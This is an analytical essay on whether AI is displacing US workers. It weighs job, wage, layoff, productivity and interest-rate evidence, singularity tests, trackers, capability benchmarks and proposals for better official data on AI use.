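These figures also raise doubts about the lowest break-even estimates and are a reason to take the higher ones seriously. Job growth averaged 17,000 a month over the six months to late 2025. If break-even was close to zero, unemployment should have been stable or falling slightly, but it was rising. This evidence isn't decisive, because the household and payroll surveys often disagree over a few months.

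Unemployment fell back to 4.0% in 2026, which fits the supply explanation better. The best evidence for that explanation is the prime-age employment rate, which was 80.7% in March 2026, the same as its 2024 average, according to Employ America. About 130 million Americans are aged 25 to 54, so if the 1.5 million missing white-collar jobs had left that many of them without work, the rate would have dropped by more than a percentage point. Most of the people who would have held those jobs are probably working elsewhere, or are too young or too old to count in this rate.

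Slow pay growth suggests that a shortage of workers isn't the only cause of slow job growth. If it were, pay should be rising faster than prices. Instead, pay has lagged behind prices, and its 3% rise in the year to November was the smallest since May 2021, according to Lichtenberg. High inflation can lower real pay for a while even when workers are scarce, because employers usually adjust salaries only once a year, but it doesn't explain why pay rises themselves have become smaller.

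Vacancies are also low. At the end of 2025 there was less than one open job per unemployed person, compared with two in early 2022. In November 2026, 28% of unemployed Americans had been looking for work for at least 27 weeks. Laura Ullrich of the job site Indeed told Lichtenberg that this is the highest share outside a recession since 1950.

Fewer workers can therefore explain most of the slowdown in total job growth since 2023, but employers must also want fewer new workers than before. *In pursuit of maximum employment*, a Minneapolis Fed article (McKay, 2026), recommends a survey measure of how many people want to work, which tracks spare labor better than the unemployment rate does. This measure would help here because it can include people who have stopped looking for work. The article describes the 2026 labor market as stable.

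### Low hiring and low firing

The unemployment rate can stay stable even when people without jobs struggle to find one. Apricitas' *The 'No Hire' Economy* describes 2023 and 2024 as a period when companies hired few people and laid off fewer than before the pandemic. Layoffs later rose close to their pre-pandemic average, while hiring fell to its 2013 level. Employers still made 5.5 million hires in March 2026, compared with 1.9 million layoffs and discharges, according to BLS figures that Gallup cites. Many of those hires replaced people who had quit or retired.

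If a share *s* of workers become unemployed each month and a share *f* of unemployed people find a job, unemployment settles at

$$u = \frac{s}{s + f}$$

With *s* at 1.2% and *f* at 28%, unemployment is 4.1%. If both rates fall by a quarter, to 0.9% and 21%, unemployment stays at 4.1%, but the average search lengthens from 3.6 months to 4.8, and the share of unemployed people who have searched for more than six months rises from 14% to 24%. The drop in hiring hurts graduates looking for a first job, and the drop in layoffs doesn't help them because they have no job to lose.

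AI could cause this pattern if companies leave positions empty because they expect software to do some of the work soon. The pattern can also come from uncertainty about tariffs, from high interest rates or, as perhaps in France, from employees staying in their jobs, which leaves fewer positions to refill. National figures on hires and layoffs aren't enough to distinguish these causes.

### Layoffs that employers blame on AI

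Asking employers may be the simplest way to find the cause. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs, tracks the job cuts that US employers announce each month and the reasons they give. In 2025 employers announced about 1.2 million cuts and blamed AI for about 55,000 of them, or 4.5%. Those 55,000 cuts, announced over a full year, equal about 3% of the layoffs and discharges in March 2026 alone.

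Challenger's count covers only cuts that companies announce, and some of those never happen. A company may also honestly cite AI when no software has taken over anyone's work, for example when it dismisses 1,000 people to save money for data centers. Challenger has a separate category for technological updates, which may include some uses of AI.

Employers have reasons both to exaggerate and to hide AI's role. Blaming AI is less embarrassing than admitting to careless hiring, and it lets a company tell investors that it will need fewer staff. But a company that has replaced people with software may fear bad publicity, political attention or a revolt among its remaining employees.

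In June 2025 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told employees that AI would probably shrink the company's office workforce. In October Amazon announced about 14,000 office job cuts in a memo that stressed how transformative AI was. Two days later Jassy told investors that the cuts were "not even really AI-driven, not right now" and were about company culture. A researcher might count 14,000 jobs lost to AI, a quarter of Challenger's total for AI job cuts that year, or none, depending on whether they relied on the memo or the investor call.

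Workers report far more job losses to AI than Challenger has counted. In a 2026 survey by Jeffrey Dixon, about 3% of respondents said they had lost a job to AI. The same share of the US labor force would be about five million people. But small percentages in surveys are unreliable. If 2% of people who had never lost a job to AI wrongly said they had, they would account for about two-thirds of the 3%. Many laid-off workers also have to guess why their employer chose them.

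New York has tried to identify layoffs caused by AI through official layoff notices. The state requires businesses with at least 50 full-time employees to give 90 days' notice of large layoffs. Since March 2025, the form has asked whether technological innovation or automation was a reason and, if so, whether the technology was AI. By early 2026, none of the companies that had filed notices, including Amazon and Goldman Sachs, had cited AI as a reason.

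If New York employers had blamed AI as often as those in Challenger's count, they would have attributed about one layoff in 22 to it. They attributed none to it, which suggests that employers give the state different reasons than they give investors. The lack of AI attributions is weak evidence that AI caused no layoffs in New York, because companies choose which reasons to name and officials can't easily check them.

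Layoff notices wouldn't cover most of the 1.5 million white-collar jobs, since employers don't file a notice when they decide not to hire. A bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced in November 2025 would require large companies to report layoffs and also the positions they left unfilled because of AI. To report those positions accurately, a company would have to know which ones it would have filled without AI.

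## Tests for an economy transformed by AI

Even if AI had caused the whole shortfall of 1.5 million white-collar jobs, that would be less than 1% of US employment. Some economists look for signs of a much larger change, in which machines do most of the work and growth speeds up year after year. *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus, 2021) proposed six tests for such a change and concluded that it was not near. Researchers at Stanford now update a similar set of tests every month.

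### When machines can drive growth on their own

Faster computers don't necessarily make the economy grow faster. If people still have to drive the trucks and cook the meals, a shortage of workers limits output no matter how cheap computing becomes. How much it limits output depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between machines and workers.

Suppose an economy has one unit of labor, *L*, and a growing number of machines, *K*. A standard formula for its output is

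$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2} K^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + \tfrac{1}{2} L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

If workers and owners of machines earn what an extra unit of each adds to output, the formula gives these results:

| Machines | Output, σ = 0.5 | Capital share, σ = 0.5 | Output, σ = 2 | Capital share, σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 1 | 50% |
| 100 | 1.98 | 1% | 30 | 91% |
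| 10,000 | 2.00 | 0.01% | 2,550 | 99% |

When σ is 0.5, going from 100 machines to 10,000 adds almost nothing to output, because there aren't enough workers to go with them. When σ is 2, extra machines stay useful and capital's share of income approaches 100%. Workers still get richer in this case, because 1% of the much larger economy is about 50 times their original pay.

With σ at 2, output per machine never falls below a quarter. If people invest a fifth of output in new machines and no machines wear out, the number of machines grows by at least 5% a year, even without additional workers. If technology also makes every machine 10% better each year, that minimum rises to 5.5% after one year and to more than 20% after 15. Growth then accelerates without limit, which Nordhaus calls a singularity. This happens only if σ stays above 1.

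Nordhaus (2017), in a draft of the same article, simulated an economy with a constant workforce, machines that improve by 10% a year and σ at 1.25. Growth became explosive only after about 70 years. By year 80 wages were growing by 200% a year, although nearly all income went to the owners of capital.

### Nordhaus's six tests

The tests check whether the US economy has the features of this model. The results come from the 2017 draft, which uses data up to about 2015.

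| Test | Reasoning | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Is σ above 1? | Otherwise a shortage of workers limits growth | Ambiguous |
| Is productivity growth rising? | Output should grow ever faster than the workforce | No |
| Is capital's share of income rising? | Machines do more of the work | Yes, slowly |
| Is capital rising ever faster relative to output? | Machines become cheaper, better and more numerous | No |
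| Is information capital a growing share of all capital? | Computers and software improve fastest, so companies buy more of them | Yes, slowly |
| Are official statistics missing fast productivity growth? | Hidden improvements in technology should raise measured productivity in the industries that use it | No |

Nordhaus found that σ for the whole economy was too close to 1 to tell whether it was above or below. Total factor productivity, the part of output not explained by the amount of labor and capital, grew fastest in the 1950s and by only 1.0% a year from 2000 to 2014. Nordhaus also found that consumers were shifting their spending very slightly away from products that were quickly getting cheaper, whereas a shift toward them would raise average growth.

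To estimate when a singularity might arrive, Nordhaus defined it as growth above 20% a year. In the simulation, growth passed 20% when capital's share of income reached about 80%. The actual share had been rising by about 0.47 percentage points a year since 2000, and at that rate it would reach 80% around 2100. By the same method, information capital would take more than a century to become dominant enough for a singularity.

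These dates are the weakest part of the analysis. They come from extending a straight line, although the theory is about acceleration, and Nordhaus called the projection of capital's share "primitive". The estimates of σ are also based on past machines. If AI can do work that earlier software couldn't, σ could rise above 1 and the older data wouldn't show it. The tests are therefore stronger evidence that no singularity was under way by 2015 than that none could come for a century.

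### Stanford's Transformation Tracker

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Transformation Tracker* (2026) follows 12 US indicators. The lab's researchers are looking for a change at least as large as the Industrial Revolution but much faster. They kept Nordhaus's tests of productivity growth, capital's share of income and information capital, and dropped the other three.

They dropped the test of σ because timely, consistent estimates are hard to maintain, and the test of hidden productivity because official accounts exclude that productivity by definition. They dropped the capital-to-output ratio because they aren't sure which way it would move. In the example with σ at 2, the ratio rises because the economy goes from one machine per unit of output to almost four. But once machines do nearly all the work and keep improving, each produces more every year, so the ratio falls unless statisticians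 count a better machine as several old ones.

The researchers added output growth, real interest rates, energy use and electricity generation. They also added the share of a product's price that goes to owners rather than workers across its whole supply chain. Suppose a company sells a server for $1,000. It spends $700 on chips, pays its workers $180 and leaves $120 for its owners. If the chipmaker buys nothing from anyone else and its owners keep $420 of the $700, owners receive $540 in all, or 54% of the price. A share of 100% would mean that machines were building machines without any paid human work. The Lab tracks this share for electronics and for the industry where it is highest.

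| Evidence of transformation, July 2026 | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Strong | Capital's share of income; software and research as a share of business capital |
| Mild | Ten-year real interest rate; information equipment as a share of all equipment; software as a share of software and research; growth in electricity generation |
| Neutral | Growth in output, labor productivity, total factor productivity and energy use; the two supply-chain measures |

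The Lab sees no decisive evidence of transformation in these grades. The growth rates of output and of the two kinds of productivity, the three indicators closest to its definition of transformation, are all graded neutral.

The researchers grade an indicator by fitting a straight-line trend to its data, usually from 1997 to 2019, and estimating how far the data typically deviate from that trend and for how long. They then simulate many possible paths for the years after 2019 and compare the indicator's latest one-year average with them. A value above 95% of the simulations counts as strong evidence of transformation, one between the 80th and 95th percentiles as mild evidence, and one in the lowest fifth as evidence against it.

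### How an old trend becomes strong evidence

After 2010, the simulated paths stay centered on the trend's 2010 value, so an indicator can get a high grade just by continuing to rise as it did before.

Suppose capital's share has risen by 0.3 percentage points a year since 1997, reaching 38% in 2010 and 42.8% in 2026. If the simulations center on 38% and 95% of them end below 41%, the 2026 value counts as strong evidence even though the trend hasn't changed. If the researchers had extended the trend to 2026, the simulations would center on 42.8% and the value would be graded neutral.

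The Lab deliberately counts the persistence of a trend as evidence, and it wants a falling indicator to recover lost ground before it gets a high grade. This is reasonable for checking whether the data are consistent with a transformation, since capital's share would have to keep rising during a transformation. But the rule can't show why the share is rising. Most of the increase came before ChatGPT, and market power, offshoring and accounting changes could all have contributed.

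The other strong grade, for the share of software and research in business capital, has the same weakness. The Lab describes both this share and capital's share of income as continuing their historical upward trends, so neither strong grade depends on a change that began with generative AI.

Chance could also produce some of the mild grades. Even if nothing had changed since 2010, each indicator would have a one-in-five chance of scoring mild or better, so 2.4 of the 12 would do so on average. Six actually did, but several indicators measure similar things, so these results don't count as six separate pieces of evidence.

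Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) lists only three mild grades for May. An earlier edition, the *Takeoff Tracker*, still graded the real interest rate as neutral. The grade was mild by July, although the same explanatory note described rates as elevated but not decisively outside their historical range. A move from neutral to mild can be a small change near the 80th percentile.

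### Productivity growth and the data center boom

The July grades show no break in productivity growth. They don't cover the third quarter of 2026, for which Reuters reported a sharp rise, but one good quarter doesn't establish a new trend. Even growth of 3% a year for several years would only match the decade after 1995, when companies were adopting computers and the internet.

Building data centers also adds to US GDP, but by less than companies spend, because imported equipment doesn't count. If a company spends $10 billion on a data center, including $7 billion on imported chips, only $3 billion adds to US GDP. That $3 billion counts even if nobody finds a profitable use for the data center.

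The data center boom could also explain three of the four mild grades. Data centers contain information equipment and use electricity, and companies borrow to build them, which pushes up interest rates. These grades may therefore reflect companies' investment in AI without being evidence that it has changed how the rest of the economy produces things.

### Why fast growth should raise interest rates

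Interest rates could give an earlier signal because they depend on what investors expect. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) argues that long-term real (inflation-adjusted) rates should rise well before transformative AI arrives.

An extra dollar matters less to people who are richer. Economists often assume that its value falls with consumption *C* in proportion to *C* to the power −γ, where γ measures the curvature of this relationship. People are also impatient and discount next year by a rate ρ. If they expect their consumption to grow at a rate *g*, lending a dollar at a real interest rate *r* is just worthwhile when

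$$\frac{(1+r)(1+g)^{-\gamma}}{1+\rho} = 1$$

For small rates this is approximately

$$r = \rho + \gamma g$$

If impatience is 1% and γ is 1, growth of 1% a year implies a real interest rate of 2%, and growth of 30% implies 31%. Someone who expects to be 30% richer next year has little reason to save, so borrowers have to offer a high interest rate.

Fear of extinction also raises interest rates, because people have less reason to save if they may not live to spend the money. If investors think there is a 2% chance of extinction each year, ρ and the interest rate both rise by about two percentage points. A high rate could therefore mean that investors expect AI either to make them rich or to cause extinction.

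In an earlier online post, Chow and colleagues noted that real interest rates for the next 30 to 50 years were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely to arrive in that time or financial markets were badly wrong about it. *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), a Mercatus Center interview recorded in March, discusses why interest rates still don't reflect Silicon Valley's growth expectations.

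Low rates rule out confident expectations of explosive growth, but they say less about small probabilities. Take a bond that pays $1 in ten years, with impatience at 1% and γ at 1. If growth stays at 2%, the real interest rate is 3% and the bond is worth $0.74 today. If growth is certain to jump to 30% after five years, the rate averages 17% and the bond is worth $0.18. Investors who give the jump a 10% chance will pay

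$$0.9 \times 0.74 + 0.1 \times 0.18 = 0.685$$

which corresponds to an interest rate of 3.8%. So a one-in-ten chance of an economic explosion within five years would raise the ten-year rate by only 0.8 percentage points, an amount that many ordinary causes could produce.

Chow and colleagues tested the link between growth and interest rates with inflation-protected government bonds from the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada. When real rates were high, growth tended to be higher over the next 10 to 20 years. These periods overlap a lot, which leaves few independent observations, but surveys of forecasters in up to 89 countries also supported the link. It applies only to long-term rates. When a central bank raises rates, growth slows over the next year or two.

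The theory also has exceptions. Uncertainty makes people save more, which lowers rates:

$$r = \rho + \gamma g - \tfrac{1}{2} \gamma^2 \times \text{variance of growth}$$

If γ is 2 and the standard deviation of growth is 10 percentage points, the last term lowers the interest rate by two percentage points. Rates might also stay low if people care mainly about how rich they are compared with others, or if AI keeps creating new products that people badly want, since an extra dollar would then remain valuable to them.

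### Bond yields around AI releases

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) looks at how interest rates on US government bonds moved around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when OpenAI, Google, Anthropic or xAI released a major model. If investors took good news about AI as a sign of faster growth, long-term rates should have risen. Instead, they fell by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities, and were still lower six weeks later.

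Many other things move bond markets, so Andrews and Farboodi repeated the calculation 5,000 times with random dates from the same years. After adjusting for testing many bonds, they found about a 4% probability that a change as large as the real one within 15 trading days of a release would arise by chance. For 30 trading days it was 13%, which is too high to rule out chance.

They also used Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events, to separate good news from bad. The typical forecast for when general AI would arrive moved closer around 17 releases and further away around the other 13. Interest rates fell mostly around the first group, which makes it hard to argue that rates fell because the new models disappointed investors.

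In the simple model, with γ at 2, the average release would have lowered expected consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points a year, or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or an end to scarcity, by 0.098 points. Over 30 releases, the reduction in expected growth would total about 1.5 percentage points a year. Andrews and Farboodi find these numbers surprisingly large and consider other explanations.

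Interest rates could fall even if investors expected AI to make the whole economy grow faster. AI might make shareholders richer while the people who set the price of safe bonds expect to earn less and therefore save more. Wealthy households might also save a large part of their gains from AI, which would increase the supply of savings. However, Daniel Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) found that rates rose around releases of open models, which anyone can download.

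A third possible explanation is that good news about AI makes US debt safer, which lowers the interest that investors demand. *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, by Kung, Paron and Hanno Lustig, points out that faster growth improves the government's finances. Official rules of thumb suggest that if productivity grew 0.1 percentage points a year more slowly for a decade, the government would lose $572 billion in revenue but save only $43 billion in mandatory spending. But the price of insurance against a US default hardly moved around the releases, which is some evidence against this explanation.

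AI releases seem to affect the bond market, but nobody can yet say what investors learn from them. If good news about AI can lower interest rates, low rates are weaker evidence that investors don't expect transformative AI.

### Why real rates have risen since 2020

Long-term real rates have nevertheless risen. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?*, studied the natural rate, the short-term real rate that would prevail once temporary shocks had passed. Many estimates of it have risen by about one percentage point since 2020. By the bond calculation above, even a modest chance of explosive growth could explain an increase of that size.

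Most of the increase in the natural rate came between 2021 and 2023, and ChatGPT appeared only in late 2022, so the timing doesn't fit AI well as the cause. Christensen and Rudebusch also added up the changes in the natural rate during the three days around each of 26 AI releases and found a total fall of 0.23 to 0.35 percentage points. This gives no support to the idea that AI news pushed rates up, but it doesn't rule out AI as a cause, because investors may learn about AI at other times.

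Government borrowing is another possible explanation for the increase in the natural rate. Thomas Laubach found in earlier research that long-term real rates rise by about 0.25 percentage points when the projected deficit grows by 1% of GDP. But the days around 52 pieces of budget news account for only about a fifth of the increase, and Christensen and Rudebusch think even that estimate may be too high. News from the Federal Reserve explains none of the increase, which they call a puzzle.

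Policymakers disagree about whether AI should lead to higher or lower interest rates. Michael Barr of the Federal Reserve has raised an estimate of the natural rate of interest because of higher productivity. Kevin Warsh, the Fed's chair, argues that AI lowers costs and inflation, so the Fed can keep rates lower.

Inflation complicates the 2026 data too. A Reuters columnist attributes some of the recent turmoil in bond markets to a rise in oil prices linked to Iran. The interest rates on inflation-protected bonds exclude expected inflation, but they still include the extra return investors want for holding bonds that are harder to sell and for the risk that real rates will change. Christensen and Rudebusch try to remove this extra return. The Stanford tracker uses the unadjusted rates, so its mild grade could reflect a change in these risks rather than in expected growth.

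The investment boom is the hardest cause to separate from expectations about AI. The same columnist cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that companies will invest $7.6 trillion in AI over five years. Asia Business Daily's *Bond Market Sees AI Boom Differently from Warsh* reports that big technology companies have already issued more than $300 billion in bonds, and that the Dallas Fed compares the effect to an increase of over 10% in the supply of long-term government bonds. Borrowers may have to offer higher rates to attract that much money. AI could therefore raise real interest rates even if lenders expect ordinary growth, because companies need the money now, whether or not the data centers become profitable.

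## Which indicators could give an early and credible warning

Nearly every indicator in these disputes has moved at some point, usually for several reasons at once. A policymaker who wants to know whether AI has begun to displace workers on a large scale needs an indicator that meets four demands:

- It moves early, before most of the losses have happened.
- Other causes don't move it in the same way.
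- The data are precise enough to show a change of the size that matters.
- It would not have raised a false alarm in the 2010s.

The 2010s are a good test of warning indicators because the mass joblessness that many people feared never came. Any indicator that signaled mass joblessness in that decade was wrong, even though machines did displace some workers.

### Grading nine indicators

| Indicator | Moves early | Hard for other causes to move | Precise | Test against the 2010s |
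|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rate | Poor | Poor | Good | False alarm |
| Prime-age employment rate | Poor | Fair | Good | False alarm |
| Labor share | Poor | Poor | Fair | False alarm |
| Productivity growth | Poor | Fair | Poor | No alarm |
| Hiring of young workers in exposed jobs | Good | Poor | Fair | False alarm around the recession only |
| Ads for exposed jobs | Good | Poor | Fair | False alarm |
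| Wages | Poor | Poor | Fair | False alarm |
| Reasons employers give for layoffs | Fair | Poor | Poor | Untested |
| Long-term real interest rates | Good | Poor | Good | No alarm |

The last column is based mostly on the historical record. Early in the decade, unemployment was high, while prime-age employment, the labor share and pay growth were low, and employers asked for more skills in job ads. Productivity growth and real interest rates were low for most of the decade, so neither would have falsely suggested that machines were transforming the economy. This doesn't show that either indicator would detect a real transformation, because neither has yet had one to detect.

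The gap for young workers in exposed industries was as large around the Great Recession as it is now but much smaller in calmer periods, so this indicator is more useful when the economy is growing.

The grades for moving early are judgments, because no country has been through a transformation by AI. Job ads and hiring get good grades because an employer can stop recruiting long before it dismisses anyone. Interest rates get a good grade based on theory, but someone who gives more weight to the fall in rates around AI releases would grade them poor.

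Productivity's grade of "fair" in the second column is also debatable. Productivity jumped in 2009 and 2010, but recessions rarely raise its growth for long. The prime-age employment rate gets a "fair" because it leaves out most retired people and students, though it falls in every recession.

An indicator's precision also depends on its data source. Meng and Chen calculate that, up to mid-2025, the monthly household survey could reliably detect a relative fall in young people's employment in exposed occupations only if the fall was about 11% or more. ADP's payroll records cover far more young workers, but they may not represent the country.

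Productivity is the least precise of the official national series. The growth estimate for the third quarter of 2026 rose by 1.3 percentage points within a month. Suppose quarterly growth rates typically differ from their average by three percentage points, and AI adds 1.5 points. After *n* quarters the standard error of average growth is roughly

$$\frac{3}{\sqrt{n}} \text{ percentage points}$$

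The extra 1.5 points are twice the standard error only after 16 quarters, or four years, which is too late for an early warning.

### What a signal is worth if recessions also produce it

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a signal should change someone's mind:

$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{P(\text{signal if AI is displacing workers})}{P(\text{signal if it isn't})}$$

All the numbers in the following example are invented. Economists start with a 10% chance that AI is displacing workers on a large scale, which is odds of 1 to 9. If it is, hiring of young workers falls in 80% of cases. If it isn't, hiring falls in 80% of downturns and 5% of other periods, and three periods in ten are downturns. The chance of the signal without AI displacement is therefore

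$$0.3 \times 0.8 + 0.7 \times 0.05 = 0.275$$

A fall in hiring of young workers raises the probability that AI is causing job losses from 10% to 24% (the odds become 1/9 × 0.8/0.275, or about 0.32). If downturns didn't affect young workers' hiring, the false alarm rate would be 5% instead of 27.5%, and the same signal would raise the probability to 64%. If economists already know that a downturn is under way, the signal is equally likely with and without AI job losses, so the probability stays at 10%.

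Suppose that ads for exposed jobs also fall, and that this signal has the same probabilities as the first. How much it adds to the evidence depends on whether a single downturn could have caused both declines.

| Evidence | Probability that AI is displacing workers |
|---|---|
| None | 10% |
| Less hiring of young workers | 24% |
| Less hiring and fewer ads, with unrelated false alarms | 48% |
| Less hiring and fewer ads, when one downturn can cause both | 27% |
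| Less hiring and faster productivity growth | 62% |

When the signals share a cause, the ads raise the probability by only three percentage points. Even a hundred more signals of this kind would leave it at 27%, because a downturn could explain all of them and has a 30% chance of happening anyway.

In the last row, productivity growth speeds up in half of the cases with AI displacement and in a tenth of those without, whether or not there is a downturn. Although this signal misses half of the real cases, it adds far more than the ads do because downturns don't cause its false alarms. The actual gain would be smaller if a downturn could also raise productivity, as happened in 2009.

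Much of the evidence on young workers since 2022 resembles the 27% row. Payroll records, job ads, LinkedIn profiles and government hiring records come from different sources and agree, so a fault in one dataset is unlikely to explain the pattern. But they cover the same occupations in the same years, so interest rates, remote work and the end of the pandemic hiring boom could have affected all four. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning* adds that occupations also differ in their exposure to tariffs and their reliance on immigrant workers.

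### A pattern that other causes would find hard to imitate

A more convincing sign of AI displacement would combine five observations. The losses would be concentrated in tasks that people hand over to AI, appear in firms that have adopted it, persist after interest rates fall, occur in several countries, and come with faster productivity growth. Each rival cause could produce some of these, but would have trouble with at least one:

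| Rival cause | What it would not easily produce |
|---|---|
| Higher interest rates | Losses that keep growing for years after rates fall |
| End of the pandemic hiring boom | Losses that continue long after the extra staff have gone |
| Remote work | A difference between AI users and other firms with just as much remote work |
| Change in US tax law | Similar losses abroad |
| Weak demand for what exposed industries sell | Several years of faster productivity growth |
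| Sending office work abroad | Losses in the countries that receive the work |

Offshoring is probably the hardest other cause to rule out using American data alone, because it can remove the same computer-based tasks as AI, continue when interest rates are low and raise measured productivity at home. But call centers in the Philippines should be hiring if American companies are moving customer service there, and shrinking along with American ones if AI is doing the work.

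Evidence from other countries helps only if they didn't experience the same shocks. The European Central Bank and the Federal Reserve both raised rates sharply in 2022 and 2023, so a similar decline in both places doesn't rule out interest rates as the cause. Japan's central bank kept its policy rate below zero until March 2024. A fall in hiring of young Japanese office workers in 2023, concentrated in jobs whose tasks people there gave to chatbots, would be harder to attribute to interest rates.

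A government that waits for the whole pattern would also miss some real effects. Comparing adopters with other firms becomes less useful as more firms adopt AI, and a clear change in productivity may take years to appear. A government could reasonably fund better data or retraining after one or two of the five observations, and keep larger, less reversible measures for stronger evidence.

Researchers can make any of these signals more credible by choosing the measure before they see the result. That would answer Noah Smith's objection that some group of workers always does worse than the rest. Anthropic's economists built their own early-warning measure for a similar reason. They hoped that work done "before meaningful effects have emerged" would be more reliable than later analysis, according to Axios' *Anthropic launches AI job destruction detector* (2026).

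### Measures of what AI can do

An earlier warning might come from tests of what AI can do. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, tests AI agents on real freelance projects that clients had paid people to do. It measures the share of projects on which human judges consider the agent's work at least as good as the professional's. The best agent initially succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for its model Claude Fable 5.2.

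A firm can't hand a project to AI before AI can do it, so a measure of AI's ability to complete projects such as architectural drawings should rise before employment falls. Most of the rival causes, such as an aging population or a rise in interest rates, wouldn't raise this measure because they don't make AI more capable.

The index can also help show when AI could have affected jobs. If agents could complete only one project in 40 in October 2025, AI doing whole projects of this kind can explain few of the missing hires of 2022 and 2023. AI could still have reduced hiring in those years by making existing workers faster.

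Progress may become even faster if AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by METR, which evaluates AI models independently of the companies that make them, examines whether this has begun. METR's small team spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data on model performance, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees, according to Lorica (2026) in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, which Mowshowitz (2026) gives as March 2024 to October 2025 in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

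Like labor economists, METR had to separate causes, since a laboratory can also improve its models faster by buying more chips or hiring more people. Its researchers were confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain the acceleration. They tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. On a simple reading, progress without that help would be about 1.2 times as fast as before, instead of twice as fast. They thought other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025.

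The size of the acceleration is uncertain. According to Lorica, the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analyzes the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 when models from other laboratories are included. Much of the evidence that METR found most informative had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic also redacted most of that evidence, so outsiders can't check the attribution to AI as they can a study based on public employment data.

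Capability measures also have a bad record on the fourth demand. Many readers mistook Frey and Osborne's 47%, an estimate of what machines could do, for a forecast of job losses. The Remote Labor Index is better evidence because it grades finished work instead of relying on experts' opinions about occupations. But it doesn't show how many firms will use the technology, or whether cheaper work will bring in enough new orders to keep people employed.

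In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect this gap between AI's abilities and its effects to be large. They consider AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but argue that the speed of human and organizational change will limit how fast society changes. For example, AI may find drug candidates sooner, but new medicines will still need years of clinical trials.

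They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and its performance on open-ended ones. In their first tests of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the papers written by AI agents. This is a good reason not to assume that METR's doubling holds for every kind of work. This concern applies less to the Remote Labor Index, where people judge designs, videos and other products that have no single right answer. But its freelance projects come with a written brief, and the client has already decided what to order and will fit the result into a larger business.

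Earlier technological revolutions support Kapoor and colleagues' view on timing. Brookings notes that these revolutions appeared in economic data years or decades later, once businesses had changed how they worked. The strongest reason to expect a shorter delay this time is that new companies don't have old routines to change. In *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI*, Goldschlag (2026) expects radical changes to come through production systems built around AI from the start, often in startups, and proposes counting such startups through their applications for employer tax numbers. That count could give an earlier signal than the payroll study, which leaves out companies founded since 2021.

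Executives also expect larger effects soon. Goldschlag reports that in the *Firm Data on AI* survey, about nine in ten said AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firm over the past three years, but only about four in ten expected no effect over the next three. These expectations are weak evidence, but they reflect adoption plans, which a capability test can't measure. Displacement could stay low for years despite a high score on the Remote Labor Index if it depends mainly on how quickly organizations adopt AI. If AI's ability was the main obstacle, much wider use and clearer effects on hiring should follow within a few years of the jump in the score between 2025 and 2026.

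### The data economists ask for

To tell which of these is happening, economists need to know who uses AI and for how much of their work. Official data measure this poorly. The Current Population Survey has no questions about AI, and estimates of the share of businesses using it in 2025 range from 9% to 78%, according to Goldschlag. In November 2025 the Census Bureau changed its question from AI use in producing goods and services to use in any business function. The new wording raised the share of firms answering yes from 10% to 17% without a sudden change in the firms themselves.

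The economist Pedro Serodio, quoted in the magazine The Argument, argues that statistical systems "are not designed to track task-level AI reallocation at monthly cadence". Well before the latest disputes, in January 2025, the American Economic Association brought together 40 economists and other experts to discuss what data they would need to track such changes.

Goldschlag makes eleven proposals, and the most useful ones for identifying AI's effects concern the Quarterly Workforce Indicators, the government hiring records that Tucker used. These come from millions of unemployment insurance records and count hires and separations by industry, place and age. They don't record occupation, so researchers can't use them to tell a bookkeeper from a driver at the same company. The Census Bureau could add occupations from tax returns, or states could require employers to report them, as Washington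 state already does.

The next step would be to link these records to firms' answers about AI use in the Census Bureau's business surveys. Researchers could then compare hiring of 23-year-old bookkeepers at firms that use AI and at similar firms that don't. They would no longer have to infer AI use from job ads or treat every bookkeeper as equally affected.

The hiring records also appear about three quarters late, and detailed answers from the Annual Business Survey can be two years old when the Census Bureau publishes them. Goldschlag suggests adding the National Directory of New Hires, a federal database for which employers must report each new hire within 20 days. Combined with data on occupations, it could show a fall in the hiring of beginners within months, without relying on data from one payroll company's customers.

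Data on whether a firm uses AI doesn't show how intensively its workers use it. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Improving federal survey data collection on AI's workforce impacts* proposes three short monthly questions on whether people use generative AI at work, how often, and whether their employer provided it. Asking these in the Current Population Survey would link each person's answers to their hours and earnings. Meng and Chen want a measure of AI hours in each occupation because their estimate of how much displacement a null result can rule out depends on that measure, which more precise employment data alone couldn't replace.

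Brookings' *Counting AI* proposes an index that would combine the detailed usage records AI companies already hold with official surveys to track AI use by industry and region. Goldschlag also proposes letting statistical agencies match the companies' business customers to government records under the agencies' privacy rules. Data from several AI companies would show more than Anthropic's records alone.

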